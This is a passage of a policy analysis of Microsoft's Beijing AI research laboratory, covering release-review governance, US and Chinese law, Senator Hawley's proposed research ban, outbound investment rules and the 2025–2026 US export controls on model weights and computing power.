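Microsoft's modified version of DeepSeek-R1 gives a similar result. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters roughly unchanged, so the one-third test depends only on the token counts. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples. If each contained 2,000 tokens and Microsoft used each one once, the total was about 0.9 billion tokens. Microsoft would then pass the one-third mark only if DeepSeek had trained the original on fewer than three billion tokens, and developers usually train models of this kind on trillions.

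The state laws could treat a small fine-tune differently if the base model were much larger. California counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for later fine-tuning, so a small modification of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations appears to produce another frontier model. But the company that fine-tuned it may not be a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intended to use. If the same company trained the base model, it is clearly a frontier developer, and a substantially modified version needs its own published report.

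This uncertainty will affect more models over time. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. (US export rules also used 10²⁶ as a threshold until November 2026, but for a different purpose.) For now, company policy is the main control on a small fine-tune from a laboratory in Beijing or Redmond.

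### What a company can enforce abroad

A company policy is useful only if the company can enforce it on the team it covers. Within one country, a single legal entity may write the release rules, employ the researchers and control the publishing account, but when the laboratory is abroad, these roles may be split between different entities.

US companies often employ researchers in China through a local subsidiary. The parent can choose the subsidiary's managers and have them adopt its release rules, but Chinese law governs the researchers' employment. China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to dismiss someone for seriously breaking its internal rules, but requires the employer to consult staff about rules that directly affect them and to make those rules known. A parent company might struggle to discipline somebody in Beijing for breaking a rule that appeared only on an English-language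 page maintained in Redmond. The employee could say they were unfamiliar with the process, as the WizardLM team did.

EU and California safety laws treat subsidiaries in different ways. In the EU, a company that has a model developed and releases it under its own name is the provider, so it cannot pass the provider's duties to the subsidiary that developed the model. California's law applies to whoever trained the model or "initiated" the training, so it could cover the subsidiary for doing the training and the parent for initiating it. The law's stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including the revenue of parent companies and other affiliates, so a subsidiary could not avoid them by having little revenue of its own.

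The publishing account is simpler to control, because the parent can limit who may upload without dismissing or disciplining anyone. It can give upload permission to a few people outside the development team and require them to see a completed review first. To stop a researcher from uploading the weights to a personal account, the company would also have to restrict access to the files, but the team needs some access to do its work.

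The training logs, test results and messages that explain a bad release may be on servers in China. China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An authority outside China could therefore demand records that a US company's Chinese subsidiary is not allowed to hand over without that approval. The company can reduce this problem by requiring the team to send test results to headquarters before release, although Chinese law may restrict some of those transfers too.

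Illinois' auditors may face the same difficulty from 2028. If a large developer trained a frontier model partly in China, an auditor who had read the company's safety framework in the United States would still need evidence that staff in China followed it.

### One global release gate or local reviewers

A company could require every open-weight model to pass through one office before release. The strongest reason is that publication is irreversible. One office can also apply the same rules to every team, keep the records that regulators may request, and notice when a team has no review on file.

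The main drawback is delay. Microsoft's teams submitted an average of about ten generative AI cases per working day in the year to June 2026. If one office had to examine all of them closely, teams would wait longer and reviewers might start approving cases without reading them properly. But most of those cases were probably not open-weight releases, so a review required only for models that the company cannot take back would have far fewer to handle.

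Local reviewers can find things that a distant office would miss. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, the model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points much more often in Chinese than in English. A reviewer who reads Chinese can investigate such a difference and ask the developers about it the same day. With local testing, the team also sends weights to Redmond and back less often, which reduces the number of exports from the United States.

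Local reviewers may report to the same managers as the developers. If a laboratory's director wants to publish before a competitor does, a reviewer whose promotion depends on that director may find it hard to object. Reviewers at headquarters also face commercial pressure, but they are less likely to work beside the people whose model they are delaying.

The better arrangement is probably for local reviewers to test the model and for someone outside the laboratory's chain of command to control the upload. That person would only need to check that the required tests were complete and that someone had dealt with any failures. They could work in Beijing, as long as the laboratory's director could not overrule them.

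## Microsoft's limits on its Beijing laboratory and the proposal to ban such laboratories

Microsoft also tries to reduce the risk from its Beijing laboratory before there is a model to review. It limits what the researchers may study and whom they may work with, and it kept them out of the teams that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, thinks Microsoft should close the laboratory instead, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill that would ban US companies from doing AI research in China.

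### The laboratory and its alumni

Bill Gates chose Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, to set up the laboratory in 1998, according to *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*, a New York Times article by Weise (2024). Foreign companies did little research in China at the time. Chinese government figures cited by The Abacus, a newsletter on AI in Asia, show that fewer than 20 multinational companies had research institutes there before 1997, and 750 did by 2005. Weise reported that the laboratory had about 200 people, fewer than the 300 or more that The Dispatch reported a year earlier.

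The researchers worked on speech recognition, computer vision and language. Their best-known result is probably the residual network, which four of them published in 2015. Until then, adding layers beyond a certain number made neural networks harder to train. In a residual network, each layer takes an input x, calculates a correction F(x) and passes on x + F(x). A layer that isn't useful can keep its correction close to zero, so extra layers do little harm. Today's language models use the same method.

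One of those four researchers, Sun Jian, later became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company. An opinion article, The Dispatch's *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create*, also names Tang Xiao'ou of SenseTime, another facial recognition company, and Li Shipeng, who led AI research at the speech recognition company iFlyTek. The Dispatch had earlier reported that former staff held senior technical posts at ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu. In August 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* also listed senior leaders at DeepSeek among the former staff. The WizardLM team's move to Tencent in 2025 was therefore a familiar career step, whichever part of Microsoft the team belonged to.

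### The limits and who reported them

Most of what is known about the limits comes from Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, described some of them at a Senate hearing in September 2023 (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*). In written answers to follow-up questions, Smith (2023) said the company's controls on AI work in China went beyond what US law required. Weise reported the GPT-4 limit, citing people with knowledge of the matter.

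| Limit | Who reported it | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in China could not join the small teams with early access to GPT-4 | Weise | To stop anyone stealing an unreleased model or taking knowledge of it to a competitor |
| No work on quantum computing | Smith, at the hearing | To keep a technology that may one day break common forms of encryption out of China |
| Restrictions on facial recognition | Smith, at the hearing and in writing | To avoid helping the Chinese authorities track people |
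| Restrictions on synthetic media, such as artificial voices and video | Smith, at the hearing and in writing | To avoid helping people make deepfakes and propaganda |
| No joint research with Chinese military institutes, and no internships, fellowships or grants for their students and staff | Smith, in writing | To avoid training people who work for the Chinese armed forces |
| No partnerships with academics at universities on BIS's Entity List or Unverified List | Smith, in writing | To avoid helping organisations that the US government restricts or has been unable to check |
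| No politically sensitive work | Microsoft, to Weise | Not explained |

The ban on recruiting from military-linked universities may be older than these statements. The opinion article in The Dispatch says that Chinese media reported it in May 2022 and that Microsoft did not comment.

The GPT-4 limit probably dates from the autumn of 2022. Weise, writing in January 2024, placed it in "last fall", which would be the autumn of 2023, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. The limit applied to the model before its release, so it may not have lasted. By April 2024 the WizardLM team was using GPT-4 to grade its own model's answers.

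Microsoft's limit on synthetic media research in China is looser than Smith's testimony suggested. He told the senators that Microsoft did not "focus on synthetic media" there, but his written answer ruled out only collaborations with outside academics on such subjects. Less than two years later, Furu Wei's group at the laboratory released VibeVoice, which copies people's voices. The release would be consistent with the written answer if no Chinese university took part, but it is hard to reconcile with what Smith said at the hearing.

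Microsoft is also more permissive with its Chinese customers than with its Chinese researchers. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, ByteDance is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. The AI models it uses through Microsoft are largely OpenAI's. Tencent is another significant customer.

The two policies conflict less than they appear to, because customers get less access than members of an early-access team. Customers can send a model questions and receive answers, but they can't see its weights. Under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft keeps the weights out of data centres in China, so it serves Chinese customers over the internet from places such as Singapore. A member of an early-access team learns what a model can do months before competitors, and may learn how it works. The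 GPT-4 limit protected that lead, but it could not stop a Chinese company from training its own model on answers it had paid for. OpenAI has privately complained that Microsoft does too little to prevent this.

### What the limits mean for a release review

A team barred from using the best models at headquarters has weaker tools for testing its own models. Developers now often test a language model by having another model write thousands of harmful requests and reword the ones that fail, and they may use a third to grade the answers. Stronger attacking models tend to find more weaknesses, so a Beijing team limited to public models could report in good faith that it found no weaknesses when headquarters would have found some.

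The reviewer therefore has to repeat the automated attacks at headquarters or at a laboratory without the limit. Weise reported that Microsoft's researchers in Vancouver could freely use OpenAI's systems and the computing power needed for advanced research. The reviewer can still send the Beijing team the wording of the attacks that worked. The team can then try them on its own model, without access to the model that generated them, to check whether further training has fixed the problem. Microsoft would first need to check that the results contained no technology that required an export licence.

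The limits also leave the reviewer with one fewer source of hidden abilities to investigate, because a team that had no access to an unreleased model cannot have trained its own model on that model's answers.

Microsoft's limits on the laboratory may make another part of safety review harder by pushing teams towards other companies' models, whose developers a Microsoft reviewer cannot question. The WizardLM and VibeVoice teams both started from such models. There is no direct evidence that the limits influenced either choice, and Microsoft teams elsewhere also build on outside models.

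None of the reported limits concerns publication. A team can avoid every forbidden subject and partner and still upload an untested model, so Microsoft also needs the release review.

### Microsoft's partial retreat from China

Microsoft has reduced its presence in China without closing the laboratory. Reuters found from corporate filings that at least 15 of Microsoft's branch offices and joint ventures there had closed in five years. In 2023 the company considered leaving the Chinese market because some executives saw too much political risk for too little return. China provided only 1.5 per cent of its revenue. Microsoft stayed partly to serve Chinese companies with businesses abroad and partly to keep access to Chinese engineers.

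Sources disagree about whether Microsoft considered closing the laboratory. Peter Lee, who leads Microsoft Research, told Weise that there had been "no discussion or advocacy" for closing it. Four people told her that closing or moving it had come up, though Microsoft's leaders supported keeping it. Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the company had considered closing it and decided to move some of its best researchers instead. The anonymous accounts are consistent, and Lee had an obvious reason to reassure his staff.

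According to Reuters' sources, Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries in 2024, and about a third accepted. The South China Morning Post (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported 700 to 800 offers, mostly to people working on machine learning. Microsoft confirmed the programme but said at the time that it affected "a small number of employees". Both estimates are several times the laboratory's headcount, so most of the offers must have gone to engineers in other parts of the company.

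Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. US export controls had also restricted what Microsoft's engineers in China could use, which would have made the company a less attractive employer.

Reuters reports that Microsoft Research Asia has opened laboratories in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo since the United States began restricting AI exports. Weise described Vancouver as a backup in case more researchers had to leave China. Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory had been running for about a year by September 2026. A model from "Microsoft Research Asia" may therefore come from a team that is subject to neither Chinese law nor the Beijing laboratory's limits.

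Other US companies have gone further. Google and Meta were reducing their activities in China by early 2024, according to Jobs & Hire's *Microsoft Stands in Question About National Security, Debates on Keeping China's AI*. IBM closed its Chinese research and development operations later that year, cutting more than 1,000 jobs. Amazon expanded its AI team in China in 2022, according to The Dispatch, but closed its cloud division's AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025.

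### The dispute over research partners and former staff

Critics accuse the laboratory of helping the Chinese armed forces and police by writing papers with military researchers and by training people who later built surveillance technology.

The evidence for the first accusation is a series of papers that the laboratory's researchers wrote with others linked to the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. The opinion article in The Dispatch singles out one paper, on making "environmental maps by analyzing human faces", and says the method helps a system better understand its surroundings "without a camera". The article calls the method one of many technologies used to build China's surveillance state.

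That description appears to come from a misunderstanding. It fits *Faces as Lighting Probes*, a 2018 computer vision paper with a Microsoft co-author. In computer graphics, an environment map records the light reaching a point from every direction. *Faces as Lighting Probes* estimates this map from the highlights on a face in a photograph, so the method does need a camera. Its most obvious use is to add an artificial object to a picture and light it realistically. Someone might learn from the highlights where a window was, but the method does not identify or follow anybody.

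The choice of partner is a more serious matter than this paper. BIS had put the university on its Entity List in 2015, three years earlier. The listing restricts exports to the university, but the exclusion for published information probably covered the manuscripts, so the collaboration may have been lawful. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Dispatch that the company complied with US export controls and sanctions, which could have been true without answering the objection. Engineers who write a paper together also exchange habits and knowledge that never appear in it.

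Smith's written rules would now forbid this partnership on two grounds, because the university is a military institute and is on the Entity List. But critics could still object to partners that the rules allow. Horizon Advisory's *Microsoft in China* criticizes joint papers with researchers at universities that "carry exposure" to China's efforts to combine military and civilian research, a description that could fit many universities that are not on a US list. The rules also bar academics employed by a listed university, but they do not clearly bar its students unless the university is a military institute. Microsoft described a broader policy to Weise, saying that it blocks students and researchers from any university affiliated with the military.

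The consultancy Horizon Advisory sells analysis of China to companies, investors and governments, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. Most of the Microsoft activities it criticises took place outside the laboratory. For example, it says Microsoft let Chinese government bodies inspect Windows source code from 2003 and used engineers in China to help maintain US defence systems. If those accounts are right, both practices are more direct security risks than a published paper.

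The second accusation, about former staff, is easier to confirm than the first but harder to evaluate. The US Treasury has sanctioned Megvii and SenseTime over the surveillance of minorities in China, and senior people at both had worked at the laboratory. *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says the laboratory trained thousands of Chinese scientists and engineers. It also lists ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, among those who passed through Microsoft's laboratories, although most accounts of his career mention only a short job at Microsoft in 2008, not one in research.

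The laboratory has been nicknamed the new "Whampoa Military Academy". The original Whampoa produced many of China's best-known commanders, and Chinese speakers commonly use its name for any institution whose graduates go on to lead a field. The nickname therefore supports the claim that the laboratory trained an industry's leaders. The opinion article in The Dispatch wrongly presents it as evidence of military training.

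At the 2023 hearing, Hawley said he understood that Microsoft recruited from Chinese state-owned businesses and that its employees later returned to them. Smith replied that, to his knowledge, employees neither came from such businesses nor went to them. He confirmed that Microsoft had about 10,000 employees in China, but neither man gave figures on where employees had worked before joining Microsoft or after leaving it.

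Hawley also said that China had used a Microsoft database of faces to train its facial recognition software. Microsoft withdrew the database in 2019 and told the Senate that it kept no data on the location of the site's users. Because the database was public, a Chinese company could have downloaded it even if Microsoft had never opened a laboratory in Beijing.

In his written answers, Smith defended the laboratory by saying that its research is public and that working in China gives Microsoft access to talented people. US researchers can use the published results too, as they have with residual networks. But the laboratory also produces experienced staff, and a Chinese company that hires them does not have to share the benefit of their experience. Without the laboratory, some of these people would probably have trained abroad and stayed there, while others would have joined Chinese companies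 sooner. Nobody has measured the size of the two groups.

### What Hawley's bill would prohibit

Hawley called for Microsoft to close the laboratory when Weise's article appeared in January 2024, posting "Shut it down", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*. He introduced the bill a year later, soon after DeepSeek released R1. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* presents the bill as a way to cut China off from American ingenuity.

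The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) contains three sets of prohibitions.

| What the bill would prohibit | When the ban would begin | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or exporting any to China | 180 days after enactment | The existing penalties for export violations, which include prison |
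| Doing AI research in China or with a Chinese "entity of concern", or transferring research information | The bill gives no delay | Fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for an individual; loss of federal contracts, licences and grants |
| Owning part of a Chinese AI company, or lending it money, if it helps the military, surveillance or human rights abuses | One year after enactment | The existing penalties under US sanctions law |

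The bill's definitions make these bans very broad. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes any automated system or software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could include a spreadsheet. An entity of concern is any university, research laboratory or company organised under Chinese law, even if it has no connection with the military. A "United States person" includes US citizens, permanent residents and US companies, as well as any company they control.

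Several provisions of the proposed ban would apply to Microsoft's laboratory. If it is organised under Chinese law, it would be an entity of concern, and because Microsoft controls it, it would also be a United States person. Its research would be illegal because it takes place in China. Microsoft's researchers in Redmond would break the law by working with it, and sending it research information would be a separate offence. Even if Microsoft moved half of a team to Vancouver, the two halves could not continue the same project.

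The bill's ban on transferring research information has no exception for safety work, so a reviewer in Redmond who sent the results of a toxicity test to the Beijing team would probably break it. The bill also has no equivalent of the EAR's exclusion for published information, so it would not protect manuscripts shared between co-authors as the EAR does.

The ban on imports could extend to companies with no laboratory in China. The bill does not define importation, so courts would have to decide whether downloading a model's weights counts. If downloading counted, Airbnb could not have downloaded a new version of Qwen, and Microsoft could not have used DeepSeek-R1 to make MAI-DS-R1. The bill makes no exception for testing, so even CAISI might have needed an amendment before it could download a Chinese model to evaluate.

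The fines are small for a company of Microsoft's size. It had revenue of $212 billion in the financial year before Weise's article, so $100 million was about four hours' revenue. Losing federal contracts would be much more serious, because US government departments depend heavily on Microsoft's software. The bill would also add the research offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a Chinese citizen with permanent residence who helped the Beijing laboratory from an office in Redmond could face deportation.

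The bill has not progressed. PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* listed it as with the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* listed it as "Introduced" in August. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

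Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the act would hold back American AI and weaken the country's technical lead. Smith had made a related argument at the 2023 hearing, saying that Starbucks and General Motors were safer with their data in a US company's data centre in China than in a Chinese company's. That is a reason to run a cloud business there, but it hardly applies to a research laboratory, for which his argument about talent is more relevant.

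The relocation figures are the best available evidence of what closure would do. Two thirds of the engineers offered relocation in 2024 did not accept. If the researchers in Beijing made similar choices, closing the laboratory would leave more than half of them looking for work in China, where Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek would be likely employers. More might agree to move if they would otherwise lose their jobs. Hawley could also reply that people already leave for Chinese companies while the laboratory is open, so keeping it open lets Microsoft train replacements who could leave too. Closure would stop that training in the long run, but Chinese companies would probably gain in the first few years.

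The proposed ban would not by itself make US companies' releases safer. It would have prevented WizardLM-2 by making the team's work illegal, but a team in Redmond could still upload a model without completing its tests.

### Whether the outbound investment rules reach the laboratory

The US government already restricts some US investment in Chinese AI. Biden administration officials privately asked Microsoft about its laboratory while they were drafting the restrictions, according to Weise. The final rules barely affect the laboratory.

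The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* took effect on 2 January 2025. It requires US investors to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese companies that develop semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and it prohibits others. For AI, the restrictions depend on the system's intended use and the amount of computation used to train it. In general, an investor must notify the Treasury if the company develops a system trained with more than 10²³ operations, and may not invest if the system was trained with more than 10²⁵. Investments in companies that develop military or mass-surveillance systems can be prohibited at lower thresholds.

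The rule also covers an investment that creates a new company to do such work, so a US firm could not avoid it by founding its own Chinese laboratory. But the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024) confirms that some transactions between a US parent and a foreign company it controls are exempt. Under this exemption, a parent may support a subsidiary's work outside the restricted fields and maintain restricted work that the subsidiary was already doing before the rule took effect.

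Microsoft can therefore keep paying for the laboratory's existing research. If it put $50 million of new capital into its Chinese subsidiary to fine-tune small models, as the laboratory had done for years, the exemption would probably apply. If the laboratory instead used the money to train a model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and had done nothing similar before 2025, the exemption might not apply and the investment could be illegal. The Treasury would have a weaker case against Microsoft for paying the subsidiary's monthly research bills, because the rule covers investments such as buying shares, not ordinary spending on services.

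Microsoft is also responsible for some of its Chinese subsidiary's investments. The US Treasury requires a US parent to take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making an investment that would be illegal for the parent. This rule would matter if the subsidiary wanted to buy a stake in a Beijing start-up, but it doesn't govern which model the laboratory trains or whether anyone tests it.

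Congress gave the outbound investment rules a basis in statute with the COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Pillsbury's *Taking a Closer Look at the COINS Act*. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes that the act still covers some investments in new facilities. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) concludes that the act keeps the core of the existing rule and extends the definition of a covered foreign company to include companies that another covered company directs or controls.

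The new law appears to be more lenient toward a company's own laboratory. The law's exceptions, as listed by Mayer Brown (2026), include transfers of funds from a US parent to a subsidiary in a country of concern such as China, with no condition on how the subsidiary uses the money. The Treasury could still narrow that exception when it writes the regulations.

The second exception, for existing work, also has a later cut-off. The 2025 rule protects restricted activities that a subsidiary was engaged in before 2 January 2025, whereas the law protects those it was engaged in before the new regulations take effect. A project that the Beijing laboratory started in mid-2025 would miss the first date but could meet the second. If Microsoft is unsure about a project, the law provides for the Treasury to give it a confidential opinion.

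## US export rules on model weights from 2025 to their repeal in November 2026

BIS's export rules cover the files, technical information and chips that a US company sends to a Chinese laboratory, while the Treasury's investment rules cover the money it puts in. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most advanced AI models on its control list for the first time. It never enforced the control and repealed it in November 2026. A release like WizardLM-2 would probably have needed no US licence for its weights before, during or after that period. The results of a company's own safety tests are more likely to need a licence.

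### What the January 2025 rule controlled

BIS controlled model weights through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips. BIS was concerned that advanced models could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applied only to closed weights, meaning those the developer had not published.

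BIS (2025) required a licence to send such weights to any country. A licence exception let companies based in the United States or 18 listed countries and territories, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, send weights to their own offices without one. The receiving facility had to meet strict security standards and could not be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. For example, Microsoft could have sent controlled weights to its own secure facilities in Vancouver, Tokyo or Singapore without a licence, but not to Beijing.

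If Microsoft had applied for a licence for its Beijing laboratory, the result might have depended on the laboratory's legal form. BIS applied a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. A laboratory organised as a Chinese company with its head office in Beijing could face that presumption despite having a US parent, but a branch office of Microsoft probably would not.

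The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports, meaning releases to foreign nationals in the United States, if the recipient was a permanent regular employee of a company based in one of the listed countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at Microsoft could have worked with controlled weights in Redmond without a licence, but Microsoft would have needed one to send the same file to a colleague in Beijing.

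The rule also exempted a closed model if its training used less computation than it would take to match the most capable published model. If matching that published model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was above the original threshold. Each major open release, including one by a Chinese company, could raise the limit. The exemption would normally also have covered a company that fine-tuned a published model, because fine-tuning adds little computation.

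BIS presumably reasoned that restricting a model's export achieves little when anyone can download one that is just as good. But computation is an imperfect measure of capability. A developer with better methods could have trained a closed model that was clearly ahead of every published one while using less computation than the limit, and the rule would not have restricted the export of its weights.

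The most unusual part of the rule covered weights trained abroad. A foreign-made item is normally outside the EAR unless it contains enough controlled US material, but foreign direct product rules extend the EAR to some items made with US technology or equipment. BIS applied this approach to weights by treating the data centre as a factory and the model as its product. If a team in Singapore trained a closed model on controlled chips using more than 10²⁶ operations, the weights came under the EAR even if they had never been in the United States. The rule also covered later fine-tuned or compressed versions.

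To guard against theft, BIS's security standards required operators to keep model weights on dedicated machines and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to leak a complete copy within six months needed extra protection. For a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, that speed is only about 63 kilobytes a second.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

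The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS did not require companies to comply with most of it until 15 May. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty about the parts that had repeated older BIS guidance. A promise not to enforce a rule also protects companies less than a repeal does, because a later administration can withdraw the promise.

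The repeal came in an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this unusual wording as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives its citation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the new rule, the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

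BIS removed entry 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Unpublished weights on a US server are still subject to the EAR, but without their own entry they would normally be EAR99. A company may still need a licence because of who will receive the weights or how the recipient will use them, for example if the recipient is on the Entity List. BIS can also require a licence by writing to a single company, without issuing a public rule. The government sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026.

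### A WizardLM-2-type release on three dates

The table compares two cases under the January 2025 rule, assuming that BIS had enforced it. In the first, a Beijing team fine-tunes a public model, sends the weights to Redmond for review and then publishes them. The second involves a much larger closed model.

| Step | Export or reexport? | Licence for a WizardLM-2-type model? | Licence for a closed model above 10²⁶ operations, if BIS had enforced the 2025 rule? |
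|---|---|---|---|
| The team trains the model in Beijing | Neither | No | No, though the weights become subject to the EAR if the team uses controlled chips |
| Beijing sends the weights to Redmond | Neither | No | No |
| Redmond returns the weights for repairs | Export | Probably not | Yes |
| Beijing sends the weights to Singapore | Reexport, if the weights are subject to the EAR | Probably not | Yes, unless the Singapore facility meets the security standards |
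| The company publishes the weights | Neither | No | No |

In April 2024, no entry on the control list named model weights, so the only export in the sequence, returning the weights from Redmond for repairs, would probably have needed no licence. Publication then took the weights outside the EAR, except perhaps those of WizardLM-2's 70B model, which the team seems never to have uploaded. Any copy of the 70B model that Microsoft still holds in Redmond remains subject to the EAR.

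In February 2025, entry 4E091 was in effect, but companies did not yet have to comply with it. It would not have covered WizardLM-2 even if they had, because on the earlier estimate, the original training and fine-tuning of the largest model together used about 2 per cent of 10²⁶ operations. The answer at each step was therefore the same as in April 2024.

As of December 2026, the entry and its foreign direct product rule are gone, so weights that a team trains in Beijing and never sends to the United States are probably outside the EAR. Sending weights back from Redmond is still an export, but it probably does not require a licence. The new controls on computing power could affect how the team trains the model, but they do not apply to the finished weights.

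US export controls would not have stopped the release on any of these dates, and Microsoft would not have learned from them that the toxicity test was missing. Chinese law might have stopped the first transfer, from Beijing to Redmond.

### What headquarters sends to Beijing

Sending material from the US to China is more likely to require a licence than sending it the other way. If Microsoft sent the Beijing team an unreleased model, some source code and the results of tests on the team's own model, all three could involve exports, but the rules would treat them differently.

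The unreleased model is the simplest case. In April 2024 Microsoft could probably have sent the weights of a model like GPT-4 to its own laboratory without a US licence, since no entry covered them. Microsoft's ban on early access to GPT-4 was stricter than the law in this respect. In February 2025 the new entry formally covered the largest closed models but had no practical effect. By December 2026 such an export would again probably not need a licence, unless there was a problem with the recipient or the intended use, or the company had received a letter.

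The export classification of source code depends on its purpose. Ordinary code for preparing training data or running a training job would normally be EAR99, but the control list covers software and technical information for developing or producing advanced AI chips. A researcher in Beijing might reasonably ask for both kinds of material when trying to make a model run faster, so someone needs to check the files before sending them.

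Test results are harder to classify. The control list includes technology for producing some dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and software and technology for building programs that break through a computer's defences. BIS classifies information by its content and purpose, so a controlled production method would still be controlled if a language model wrote it in response to a tester's question.

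Suppose that a reviewer in Redmond asks a new model for ten methods of producing a listed toxin, and a chemist judges that three of them would work. The reviewer could send Beijing several kinds of result:

- The score, three out of ten, describes the model and would not help anybody make the toxin. It is very unlikely to need a licence.
- The ten answers might contain controlled technology, although anything copied from a public textbook would be outside the EAR.
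- The chemist's marks could turn a mixture of right and wrong answers into usable instructions. That judgement is new information, even if every answer draws on public sources.

The most useful feedback for repairing the model may therefore be the most likely to need a licence. The Beijing team can learn from the score that the model has a problem, but not which answers to correct. If Microsoft shared the marked answers from its safety review, the team could train the model to refuse those requests, but Microsoft might have exported weapons technology by sharing them.

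Cyber tests raise the same problem. A successful test can produce a working attack, and sending it to the development team could transfer controlled software. The risk is lower if the test uses a known flaw and the attack is already public. BIS also has a licence exception for cybersecurity items, which generally treats a US company's subsidiary more favourably than other recipients in China, but it has conditions that the company would need to check before sending the file. Some nuclear and military information falls under the rules of other government departments, so a BIS licence might not be enough.

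A reviewer could also break the rules without sending anything abroad. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads the marked answers in Redmond, this may be a deemed export to China. The 2025 exemption for permanent employees covered only model weights, so it would not have applied to documents like these.

A company can avoid much of this by fixing the model at headquarters. Reviewers there could write example refusals, train the model on them and publish the result without sending the answers or the weights back to Beijing. The development team would learn less about its own model and might repeat the mistake. As a compromise, the company could send the team pass rates by category and a set of harmless requests that use the same wording tricks. Staff trained in export control would still need to check the set, but it would be much safer to share than a chemist's corrections.

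### Section 744.24 and the Beijing laboratory

The November 2026 rule controls computing power more closely than weights. Under section 744.24 of the EAR, it requires a licence for chips in a foreign data centre once the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

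BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For one chip,

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each value. National Law Review (2026) puts an NVIDIA H100 at 15,832, so 758 of them are needed to exceed the limit. With NVIDIA's newer B300, 223 are enough. The limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, whether it is at one data centre or spread across several linked ones.

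This is a lot of computing power for fine-tuning but little for training a frontier model. If 757 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They could complete the fine-tuning estimated earlier for WizardLM-2 in about 13 minutes. Training its base model would take around three months, and training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years.

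Section 744.24 would affect a US company's Beijing laboratory only if the laboratory used a data centre outside the United States, exceeded the limit and counted as a company headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review article, the section does not cover chips in US data centres, because those chips have not been exported. The section therefore does not apply to a Beijing team that trains its models on servers in Virginia, however much computing power the team uses.

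It is unclear whether the laboratory counts as a company headquartered in China. Section 744.24 covers companies that have either their headquarters or their ultimate parent there. A Chinese subsidiary with its head office in Beijing could meet the first condition even though its parent is in Washington State. In the same rule, BIS also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries. It expressly exempted recipients with a US parent from that requirement, but did not add the same exemption to section 744.24.

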